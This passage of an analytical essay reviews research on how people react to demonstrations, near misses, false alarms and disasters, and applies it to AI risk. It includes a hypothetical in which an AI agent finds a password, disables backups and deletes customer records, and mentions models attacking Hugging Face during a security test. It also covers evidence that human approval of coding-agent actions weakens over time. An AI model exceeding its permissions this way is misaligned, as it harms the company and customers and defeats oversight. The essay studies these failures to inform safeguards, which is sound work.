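No published experiment seems to have tested how the public's beliefs change when people learn of laboratories' tests of misbehaving models, or how live demonstrations affect legislators. Heavy press coverage of a test would show that it drew attention, but not that it changed beliefs. Legislators who accept an invitation to a demonstration are probably already interested, so we cannot tell from their later statements what they would have thought without it. A demonstration could also persuade them that their country needs better AI systems to keep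 up with rivals, instead of stricter rules.

### The objection that demonstrations are staged

Sceptics can respond to almost any demonstration by saying that the testers arranged it. The testers wrote the scenario, often left the model few options, and may have hinted at the behaviour they were looking for. A model trained on human writing may then just be continuing the story in the most obvious way.

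How much this matters depends on how often a model with no dangerous tendency would behave the same way. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a tendency, and that a model with the tendency would misbehave in the test 90% of the time. If a model without it would misbehave 80% of the time because of the hints, seeing the misbehaviour should raise the sceptic's estimate only to 11%. If removing the hints lowers that 80% to 10%, seeing the misbehaviour should raise the estimate to 50%. Testers can therefore answer much of the objection by running the scenario with and without the hints and publishing every result.

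Defenders of these tests can also point out that engineers stage car crashes because people would die if they waited for real ones. A model connected to real tools can also do real damage while acting out a story. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a security test. These points justify taking safeguards seriously even if the misbehaviour was only role-play. They don't show how often such misbehaviour would happen outside a test, and a sceptic who doubts that the tested situation will ever arise in real use can accept them all.

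### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to learn about the same AI risk from statistics, a simulation or a live demonstration, with a control group that learned nothing about it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer a survey, read a packet of material and answer the survey again. One of the packets consists of articles on severe, large-scale risks from AI. Researchers could keep that procedure and add the other formats.

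Researchers would do best to begin with a failure whose rate they can measure, such as an AI agent deleting files it was told to keep. They could then give everyone the same true odds in different forms and see whether a form made people more accurate or only more worried. They should give everyone in the simulation group a representative set of draws, or at least record what each person drew, so that luck doesn't hide the effect as it did in the dice game. They would also need to split the demonstration group in two and tell only one half how many attempts the testers made.

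Besides asking for probabilities, the researchers should give participants a choice with a cost, such as paying for a slower but safer agent, and repeat the measurements some months later. In the opioid trials, patients in the two groups had similar intentions immediately afterwards, and the difference between them appeared only at the nine-month follow-up. The experiment would also have to be large. Wegwarth and colleagues calculated that they needed 150 people per group to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, and detecting one of five points would take roughly nine times as many.

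## Near misses, small harms and false alarms

Unlike a demonstration, which researchers can stage and repeat when they like, a near miss happens in ordinary use, usually once, and people have to decide what it meant. They can conclude that the system withstood the danger, or that it avoided failure only by luck. In experiments, people tend to draw the comforting conclusion when they see no damage, and to be more careful when they can see how close the damage came.

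### Judging a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Raters gave the manager who avoided failure by luck about the same marks as the successful one, but rated the manager whose mission failed quite differently. An organisation that promotes people on results would therefore reward some of them for luck.

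Other experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could fail. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the comparison group did not see a final paragraph about near misses. People who read that paragraph made riskier choices and felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Barron and Yechiam found a similar mismatch between students' beliefs and their choices.

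*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect in household decisions. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, participants included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, and both groups made the same mistake. Participants whose home had escaped flooding by chance chose less flood insurance than those without a near miss, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened.

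Worrying less after a few harmless storms is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a household thinks severe storms flood its house either 10% or 30% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Its estimate for the next storm is 20%. Three storms without a flood make the lower rate about twice as likely as the higher one, so the estimate should fall to about 16%. But if the household knows from good records that the rate is 20%, three storms without a flood should not change its estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation for their results, but it does not explain well why people felt safer without revising their estimate of the probability.

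These decisions were hypothetical, so nobody risked a real house by turning down the insurance. The experiments are good evidence of how people interpret near misses, but weaker evidence of how much families in a storm's path would change their plans.

### Two readings of the same event

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) showed that the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

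A house may escape a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. If the owner comes to think of the house as safe, Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the escape a *resilient* near miss. If the owner notices that a slightly different pattern of trees would have let the mud through, it is a *vulnerable* one.

The contrast goes beyond wording, because a description that stresses vulnerability usually adds facts about harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who read about an earlier near miss without consequences, people who read about one with conspicuous bad effects, and people who read about neither. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane. It also made them more optimistic in general, which helped to explain their choices, but it didn't change their appetite for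 risk. Someone who wants to prevent complacency may therefore need to point to damage, which some near misses don't cause.

The evidence that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them is less conclusive than the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman suggests in AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, where he calls the research "unequivocal". *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students each chose 400 times where to live in a simulated world. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds and hit about 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck every ten rounds on average and hit about 9%. Any one house in either risky village therefore had the same 0.9% chance of damage per round, and students could see the odds on the screen throughout.

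The researchers measured how much more often people moved house immediately after a disaster than before it:

| Who was hit | Rare, widespread disaster | Frequent, small disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own house | +53 points | +45 points |
| Other houses in the same village | +14 points | +8 points |
| Another village | No clear change | No clear change |

Near misses made these students slightly more cautious, even though they lost points by moving. Dillon's distinction may explain why. The students could see the harm in the blackened houses around their own, whereas a harmless near miss in the hurricane experiments left nothing to see. But the students' caution was not especially sensible. They could already read the odds, so they learned nothing new about the odds from a near miss, and moving within the same village did not change the danger.

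Small disasters also drove fewer people away. After the first disaster that damaged their own house, 52% of students left the village if the disaster was widespread, compared with 28% if it was small. Each victim lost about the same number of points, so the difference came from what happened to the neighbours, or from how rare such disasters were. Most of the reaction ended within a round. If people respond to AI failures in the same way, a long series of small failures could cause as much harm as one large failure and provoke much less change.

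Some near misses alarm people who were not present. In a field study and two laboratory experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) found that near-miss terrorist events heightened public concern, which then declined with time, as it does after real attacks. A bomb that fails to go off still shows that someone is trying to kill people, so the public may find it hard to see the failure as a sign of safety.

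Surveys about close calls at work can also suggest that near misses make people more careful. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, the 106 who reported a near miss in the past year were more likely than others to rate farm risks highly. But students who do the most dangerous jobs will have more close calls and more reason to think farming is dangerous. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who has the near miss.

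### When survived anomalies become the standard

Organisations can go further than individuals and relax their formal rules after a lucky escape. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA did this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one.

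The flight had succeeded, and so did later flights on which engineers found more erosion. They studied the damage and concluded that a ring could lose some material and still seal the joint, and that the second ring would act as a backup. They came to expect erosion, which the design did not allow, and to accept it within a certain range. In January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint leaked and Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

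Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the engineers and managers followed the procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before it. That makes the process more dangerous than the complacency in Dillon's experiments, which a reminder of the original odds might correct. Once an organisation has changed its standard, staff compare the next anomaly with the last one they survived, and an honest check against the current rules will find nothing wrong.

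The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people and injured nearly 200, also followed a series of near misses. Andrew Hopkins recounts in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) that the same tower had released clouds of flammable vapour six times in the previous ten years, but none ignited. Staff investigated every release but never questioned the design that kept causing them, and after the explosion investigators had to piece the history together from scattered records.

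Those six releases contained information that a count of explosions would have missed. The chance of an explosion depends on how often vapour escapes and how often the escaping vapour ignites. If, for illustration, one release in ten ignites, six releases in a decade imply a 47% chance of at least one explosion (1 − 0.9^6), and a 53% chance that a manager looking back on the decade would see none. If somebody records near misses, an organisation can use them to estimate how often vapour escapes without waiting for a disaster.

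Hopkins blames the failure to learn mainly on how BP was organised. Managers' pay depended partly on injury statistics, which mostly reflect slips and falls, but not on measures of gas leaks. BP had ordered a 25% cut in operating costs, and its senior safety experts could write standards but not make a site manager follow them. A specialist at the refinery understood the significance of the close calls but had little influence. In a company like this, persuading people to see a near miss as an almost-disaster would achieve little unless someone also had the money and authority to act.

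Histories of disasters can make the warnings look clearer than they were. In the same issue of Risk&Regulation, John Downer reports that the sociologist Barry Turner investigated 85 disasters and found that unheeded warnings had preceded every one. Turner's cases were all disasters, so they cannot show how often similar warnings were not followed by one. Texas City had hundreds of unintended gas releases and fires every year, and the six from the tower stood out only after somebody had grouped them.

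Managers can make staff more willing to report near misses. According to BYU News's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project. An organisation may therefore report more near misses because it has become more careful, not because its work has become more dangerous. Any public count of AI incidents could also rise for either reason.

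### When a warning turns out to be false

A false alarm differs from a near miss because the danger people were warned about never arrives. People often confuse the two. Sandman argues that, until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) also found wide disagreement among Americans about what counts as a false tornado alarm. The National Weather Service counts any warning without a confirmed tornado in the stated area and period. Its false alarm ratio is

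false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

and it is about 75% for tornadoes.

Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable. Let *C* be the burden of taking shelter and *L* the harm that sheltering would prevent if the warning were correct. Sheltering is worthwhile on average when (1 − false alarm ratio) × *L* is greater than *C*. With a ratio of 75%, *L* must be more than four times *C*, and with a ratio of 90%, more than ten times. Both conditions are easy to meet when shelter means half an hour in the basement and the harm is death. The threshold is higher for any single house, though, because a tornado hits only part of the warned area. A higher ratio should mainly affect people for whom precautions are burdensome.

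The "cry wolf" effect is weaker in real behaviour than forecasters have feared. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor part in South Carolinians' decisions about Fran. Bertha was also a near miss of the kind that made people complacent in the experiments, so the laboratory effect may not always be large in real storms.

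The tornado studies disagree. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter tested whether differences in the false alarm ratio across the United States affected deaths and injuries. Trainor and colleagues report that Simmons and Sutter found 29% to 40% more casualties where false alarms were common. Casualties only indirectly measure whether people took shelter, so Trainor's team asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but their impressions of how often alarms were false did not follow the actual rate.

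People may learn to ignore warnings without being able to say how often the warnings have been wrong, much as the lucky near-miss groups felt safer without changing their stated odds. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect whether people take shelter. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether the person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who pay attention to warnings also notice the false ones. Almost all respondents lived with frequent false alarms. The average county ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents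 lived where every recorded warning had been false. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a reliable warning system became unreliable.

Trust can still collapse locally after repeated false alarms. Nautilus interviewed a resident of Carnation, a town where the evacuation siren has gone off falsely several times. "I just don't trust it anymore," said the resident, who would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But issuing fewer warnings can also do harm. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings.

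The tornado results are hard to apply to warnings about AI catastrophe. These warnings rarely name a place or a deadline, so nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio. A sceptic may count every uneventful model release as a false alarm, while the person who gave the warning may still expect to be proved right. The two will also disagree about whether safeguards were necessary if a developer adds them in response to a warning and nothing happens. A company also loses far more by delaying a powerful model than a household loses by spending half an hour in a basement, so it has a much stronger reason to ignore warnings it thinks are usually wrong.

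### How people might react to a small AI failure

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear out old files. The agent finds a password, turns off the backups and begins deleting customer records. It stops a few minutes later because the company's prepaid computing credit runs out. Staff recover all but a dozen records. The company could truthfully announce that the incident affected almost no customers, even though an outside investigator would find that nothing designed to stop the agent had worked.

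The experiments suggest that the company's announcement would reassure people and the investigator's report would make them more careful, particularly if it showed what the agent had been about to delete. The report would be even more persuasive if it gave the probability of a serious loss. For example, if agents at the company exceed their permissions 20 times a year, and each time there is a one-in-ten chance that luck won't prevent a serious loss, the company has an 88% chance of at least one such loss within the year.

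People's reactions would also depend on how close they were to the harm. The engineers who spent the night recovering files were harmed by the failure themselves, like the students whose houses were hit. Most other people would be more like the students who saw a disaster in another village and stayed where they were. The response to failed terrorist attacks suggests an exception, since people who see themselves as possible victims may worry about an event that did not harm them. So customers who use the same agent might react more strongly than people who have never heard of it.

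Identifying a clear cause could help or hurt. Some earlier research suggests that people continue to trust a warning system if they understand why an alarm was false. But a narrow explanation can also lead people to stop investigating too soon, as happened at Texas City. If the company traces the failure to one badly stored password and changes it, managers may consider the problem solved even though no one has explained why the agent turned off the backups.

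Much would then depend on whose explanation people heard. The company has a commercial reason to stress that the damage was small, and critics of AI have reasons to stress what might have happened. Commentators divided similarly over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Dillon considers it an open question which interpretation prevails when people who interpret an event differently discuss it. None of these experiments compared a company's explanation with an independent investigator's, so the advantage of an independent account is plausible but unproven.

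People who take the agent's failure seriously may not worry more about an AI catastrophe. Someone could stop giving agents access to customer records and still regard human extinction as science fiction. Researchers would need to ask about the two dangers separately, because a near miss involving deleted files is direct evidence only about the smaller one.

Complacency is probably a greater risk inside the companies, where such failures can recur often enough to seem normal. *You're missing your near misses* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, argues that probably no technology company puts as much effort into a near miss as into a real incident. Near misses are far more numerous, and nobody has time to investigate them all. A company could instead investigate every case in which something other than an intended safeguard prevented the harm, along with a random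 sample of the rest. In the example, the company would investigate the deleted records because a billing limit had stopped the agent.

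## Behaviour after disasters and after long safe periods

Many of the experiments on near misses asked people what they would do about an imaginary storm. Insurance sales, hotel bookings and driving records show what people do when the danger is real and precautions take money or effort. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because researchers can't assign disasters at random, and people who live through one may differ from others in many ways.

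### Flood insurance in the United States

American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, since ordinary home policies don't cover floods. The federal government sets the premiums, which stay almost the same after a flood. Most communities have decades of flood records and public maps of the areas at risk, so a well-informed homeowner learns very little from one more flood.

Some homeowners do buy insurance after a flood. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compared insurance sales before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. In the flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. When another flood struck the same community, the rise and fall repeated.

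This is good evidence that floods cause the rise, because the timing of a flood in any given place is close to random and sales showed no trend beforehand. The fall is harder to interpret. Gallagher's data track the number of policies in each community, not individual households, so people may have forgotten the flood or moved away and sold their houses to newcomers who never saw it. Sales soon dropped back in growing communities but stayed near the higher level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contribute to the fall. But the reaction to floods was not clearly different between counties where many people moved in and counties where few did.

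Under either explanation, homeowners rely on a short record. The typical county in the data had three large floods in 18 years, or about eight in 50 years. For a homeowner who counts all 50 years, another year with a flood raises the observed rate from 8 in 50 (16%) to 9 in 51 (18%). For a homeowner who counts only the last five years and has seen no flood in them, the rate rises from zero to one in five, then returns to zero once the flood is more than five years old. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full 50-year history and could not reproduce the actual pattern of sales. A simulation that gave recent floods more weight fitted better.

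Insurance sales also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with places that flooded. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded places, and it lasted six years. Local news in these markets carried three times as many flood stories when there was a large flood. Within a market, people far from the water reacted as much as people close to it. People also reacted just as much when the flooded community's history was unlike their own, so the coverage prompted them to act without teaching them much about their own risk.

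Most people will learn about any AI incident from the news, as these viewers learned about floods. The result suggests that news of harm to others can change people's behaviour for years, even when the change costs them money, though less than direct harm does. Applying this to AI requires some caution, because the viewers already knew what a flood was and could buy insurance against its cost, while nobody sells an equivalent for an AI catastrophe.

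Floods with above-average costs per person raised insurance sales no more than less costly floods did. All of them were serious enough for the president to declare a disaster, so the comparison doesn't cover minor floods. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found that recent floods raised purchases only temporarily.

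### Where people built after a great flood

Insurance records cover a few decades, but the worst floods can be a century or more apart. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) covers 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries inside and outside the region of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. Seven extreme floods struck the Vltava region in that time. For each flood, the study compares how high above the nearest watercourse people built new settlements in the 25 years before it and in the generations after it.

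In the first generation after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the second generation, they built at about the old height again, and this did not clearly change in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. In the terms of the laboratory research, a survivor's grandchildren know the flood only by description, and this was not enough to keep them away from the river.

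The details weaken this conclusion. New settlements also moved uphill in the comparison area outside the Vltava region, and they moved further there than inside it, so something other than the floods may have pushed people uphill in both places. The share of new settlements inside the flood zones did not differ clearly before and after floods. Founders may also have remembered the danger and accepted it, because they needed water every day and a great flood came only once in several generations. The study is consistent with societies forgetting within two generations, but it cannot distinguish forgetting from knowingly accepting the risk.

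### Drivers after a crash and investors after a slump

O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?*, put cameras and accelerometers in the cars of 254 drivers aged 16 and 17. They counted how often per 1,000 miles each driver started, braked or turned hard enough to exceed a set force. Among the 41 drivers who had a severe crash, the rate of these risky manoeuvres fell in the first month afterwards, held steady in the second and rose in the third. Drivers who had not crashed showed no change at comparable times. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash*, the rate initially fell by about 34%, and the later rise did not bring it back to its pre-crash level.

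Part of the drop might have happened even if the teenagers had learned nothing from the crash. A teenager may be more likely to crash during an unusually reckless month, and a calmer month would then tend to follow. Parents may also have kept a closer watch for a while. A return to normal after a reckless month does not explain the rebound in the third month, but parents relaxing their watch could. With only 41 crashes, the timing is approximate.

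Hertwig and Wulff suggest that after harm, people go through an "experiential refractory period", in which they stay alert and act as if the danger were more likely than it is. They think each safe trip then weakens this effect. They also cite research in which people injured in collisions were still unusually distressed up to three years later. The two findings come from different groups of people, but they suggest that distress after an accident can last longer than the extra caution.

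Stock market losses seem to affect behaviour for longer. Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, used decades of American household surveys to test whether people who have lived through bad markets later avoid investing. Their main measure, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) digest *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), was a weighted average of market returns on stocks and bonds during the lives of each household's members. The study covers good decades as well as bad ones, although its title refers to people who grew up in the Great Depression.

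People who had lived through poor stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put less of their money in them. Recent returns mattered most, but returns from early life still had an influence several decades later. *Depression Babies* says this could explain why few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after the poor markets of the 1970s, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a boom. The published version adds that people who had lived through low stock returns were more pessimistic about future ones, and that those who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds.

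These results control for age, survey year and household characteristics such as wealth, so they don't simply reflect the caution of older people. But people born at the same time share many experiences besides stock returns, and researchers can't randomly assign birth years. The caution could last partly because of the hot-stove effect, since people who stay out of the market gain no new experience of owning stocks. This explanation is incomplete because anyone can look up past stock returns.

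### People who live with a danger and people who hear about it

Residents and foreigners often learn about the same danger in different ways. From September 2000, a wave of attacks in Israel struck hotels, restaurants and cafés, and people died in every month until October 2003. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, used official hotel statistics to compare how foreign tourists and Israelis responded. In October 2000, foreigners' hotel nights dropped by almost 60% and Israelis' by about 10%. Between October 2000 and October 2001, foreigners' nights fell by 80%, while Israelis' rose by 20%. Israeli coffee shops' revenue also grew in 2002 and 2003, even though the attacks continued.

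Yechiam and colleagues argue that most Israelis went out many times without coming to harm, and that these safe outings gradually outweighed the news of attacks, while foreigners had only the news. But the two groups also faced different choices, since a tourist can easily holiday in another country, whereas an Israeli who wants to avoid Israeli cafés must give up cafés or travel abroad. Some Israelis also went out out of solidarity, as the owner of a bombed restaurant in Haifa found when he reopened. Hotels cut their prices too, although the best deals came in January 2001 and Israeli bookings kept rising after that.

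Hotel totals cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, so the researchers also telephoned 152 residents of Haifa. Forty per cent said they had planned to visit restaurants less because of the attacks. Of these, 42% had dropped the plan, typically after about a month, and only one person in the survey had moved in the opposite direction. The answers relied on memory, but they suggest that the recovery came from individuals changing their minds.

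An experiment with 78 Technion students removed the differences in cost, price and solidarity. The safe option nearly always lost 2 agorot (about half a US cent) and the risky one 1 agora, but in one round in 200 they lost 8 and 200 agorot respectively. The average losses were almost identical, at 2.03 and 1.995 agorot. Students who divided 100 rounds between the options in advance assigned 42% to the risky one. Students who chose round by round and saw each result took the risky option 69% of the time, even though the screen showed them the same odds. Only four students suffered the large loss, and all four still chose the risky option more often than the safe one afterwards.

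The two groups had 24 students each, and the difference between them was barely significant on a one-sided test. The result agrees with the larger experiments by Erev and colleagues, in which feedback also moved choices away from the stated odds. Together with the hotel figures, it makes it plausible that personal experience contributed to the Israeli recovery, but nobody can say how much.

Yechiam and colleagues see the recovery as good. They praise Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York, for telling people to shop and dine out after the September 11 attacks in 2001. When a danger is rare and people can do little about it, carrying on limits the economic damage. The same process would be harmful if people returned to an activity that they could have made safer. If people respond similarly to AI incidents, those who use AI every day should calm down sooner than those who only read about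 it. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about their AI use and worries before and after an incident.

Experience may also explain why South Koreans stayed calm about North Korea's missile tests but not about COVID-19. Hertwig and Wulff quote a journalist who woke in Seoul in May 2017 to news of a launch, waited for sirens that never came, and found the hotel's breakfast buffet packed. By 2020 North Korea had also carried out six nuclear test explosions. None of this had hurt people in Seoul, whereas official secrecy and poor infection control during the earlier MERS outbreak had caused panic.

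The contrast also has simpler explanations. A missile test is not an attack, so ignoring one may be sensible. Ordinary people also have no way to stop a missile, whereas they can wear a mask during an epidemic. Governments learn from failure in ways that have little to do with public fear, so South Korea may have done well in 2020 because its officials were better prepared, regardless of what its citizens remembered.

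### When nothing seems to happen

Climate change is a better parallel for people who have heard warnings for years without suffering obvious harm. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) set out to explain why the governments and citizens of many countries showed little concern about climate change. Weber argues that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how they judge a risk. People who know global warming mainly through statistics have little in their own lives to make them worry.

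If Weber is right, extreme weather should make people more concerned about climate change. Gallagher lists a 2013 weather study by Deryugina among those that found sharp changes in people's beliefs after an environmental event. But local weather is a poor guide to a global trend, because a hot summer can happen without climate change and a cool one can happen despite it. People who become worried because of a heatwave could also stop worrying after a mild year.

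Weber also cautions that worry may be necessary for people to act but may not be enough, and that making people more worried about one risk may make them less worried about others. A campaign about AI catastrophe could therefore raise concern without leading to any precautions, or could draw attention away from dangers that deserve it more.

A long safe period can also result from precautions. Hertwig and Wulff call this the "curse of success" and give the example of measles. Vaccination has worked so well that few younger people have seen the disease. They can conclude either that vaccination should continue or that measles is nothing to worry about. In the first half of 2019, 182 countries recorded 364,808 cases, the highest figure since 2006. Hertwig and Wulff think forgetting the disease explains part of the decline in vaccination, alongside exaggerated fear of side effects. We can't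 tell how large that part is from the case count alone, since some families also lack access to vaccines.

Safeguards on AI could create the same ambiguity. Suppose AI systems would cause a serious accident in 10% of years without safeguards, and safeguards cut that to 1%. The chance of ten years in a row without a serious accident is then about 90% (0.99^10). It would be the same if AI were ten times safer and the safeguards did nothing. Someone who only counts accidents cannot tell these two cases apart, and could cite a decade without one as a reason to remove the safeguards. Records of the failures that safeguards caught would distinguish the two cases.

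### Approving what AI agents do

People who use AI coding agents build up safe experience unusually fast. These agents write software and can also run commands, delete files and use the internet. Many ask permission before an action, so a user may make dozens of small decisions about risk in a day, nearly all of which end well.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

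Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention to danger. Some users may also have turned off the prompts only because they learned where the setting was. The people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay, so the figures don't show how a typical beginner would change.

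*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' conversations with coding agents, gives similar rates of interruption, between 3.5% and 5.2%. Users objected far more often after the agent had finished, sending a correction after roughly 46% of prompts, so they were clearly paying attention to the results. A correction afterwards is enough to fix bad code, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file or published a password.

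Prompts for approval are supposed to prevent such actions, but users seem to pay them little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they check more carefully when a decision seems substantial.

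A controlled test provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

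The fall fits the idea that people become less vigilant after safe experience, which is often called *automation complacency* when they are supervising a machine. Habit may not explain all of it, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers could also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. Still, the prompts would be a poor safeguard even if real users caught twice the 13.6% that testers did.

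Skipping checks can be reasonable when the possible harm is small. If one command in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of damage, a perfect check is worth 50 cents per command, and a busy programmer may prefer to save the time. The habit becomes a problem if it carries over to an agent that could do a thousand times as much damage, because the user's experience up to that point would look the same.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who knew about incidents involving coding agents were not more careful. Nearly three quarters knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving these agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the rest. For most types of action, developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational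 harm if it failed also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

News of an incident probably does not make developers careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and tire of prompts, although the link between knowing of incidents and careless approval remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve things carelessly may also know of incidents because they caused them. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages would not hold for developers in general. The results are still evidence against the assumption that people who hear of small AI failures will automatically supervise AI more closely.

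Wu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's more reassuring interpretation, that people who give agents more freedom watch them in other ways. Developers who allowed more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code tended to take more care over several kinds of risky action. This may be because inspecting the changes gives people something concrete to look at, or because careful people do both.

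### How long concern lasts

Hertwig and Wulff describe a typical course for the psychological weight of a disaster. It jumps when the event happens and then decays, at a rate that depends on the event. Psychologists usually model the fading of one person's memory as an exponential curve:

weight after time *t* = initial weight × e^(−*kt*)

A larger *k* means faster forgetting. If the weight halves every two years, about 3% remains after ten. For shared memory of cultural works such as music, a sum of two such curves fits better than one, giving a steep early drop followed by a long tail. If memory of an AI incident follows the same pattern, extrapolating from the first few months will overestimate how fast it fades later.

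The studies of real behaviour found very different rates:

| Experience | What researchers measured | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in one's own country | Plans to visit restaurants less | About a month for the 42% who dropped the plan |
| A severe car crash | Risky manoeuvres | Partial rebound in the third month |
| A flood elsewhere in the television market | Insurance policies | Six years |
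| A flood in one's own community | Insurance policies | Nine years |
| An extreme flood in the region | Height of new settlements | About one generation |
| Poor stock returns | Stock ownership | Several decades |

The type of harm is only one reason for the differences. A driver has to get back in the car and soon has dozens of safe trips, while an investor can avoid stocks for life. Precautions also differ in whether they need renewing. A homeowner must pay for insurance every year, so the house soon goes uninsured once the owner's caution fades, but a village built on a hill stays there even after everyone has forgotten why.

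Caution learned from experience protects people fairly well against frequent disasters, but has usually worn off before a rare one returns. In a county with a one-in-six chance of a large flood each year, roughly the typical rate in Gallagher's data, the chance of another flood within nine years, while some of the extra insurance is still in place, is 81%. If the annual chance is 1%, the chance within nine years is under 9%.

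Gallagher suggests making the response last with insurance that runs for several years or renews automatically. Governments could do something similar after an AI incident by adopting rules that stay in force until someone repeals them, as some laws passed after other disasters do. But such rules would preserve whatever people believed when they were most alarmed. Homeowners who saw a flood on television bought insurance whether or not the flood was evidence about their own risk, and some of them may have bought more than they needed. If officials had to review a rule after a fixed period, using evidence collected in the meantime, the precaution would not lapse unnoticed and they would have a chance to correct it.

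## Past disasters, government action and the dispute over AI warning shots

How individuals react to danger only partly predicts what a government will do. A worried homeowner can buy flood insurance right away, but a government can act only when enough officials, legislators and interest groups agree on a measure. Political scientists have studied how some disasters lead to laws and why many others do not lead to any.

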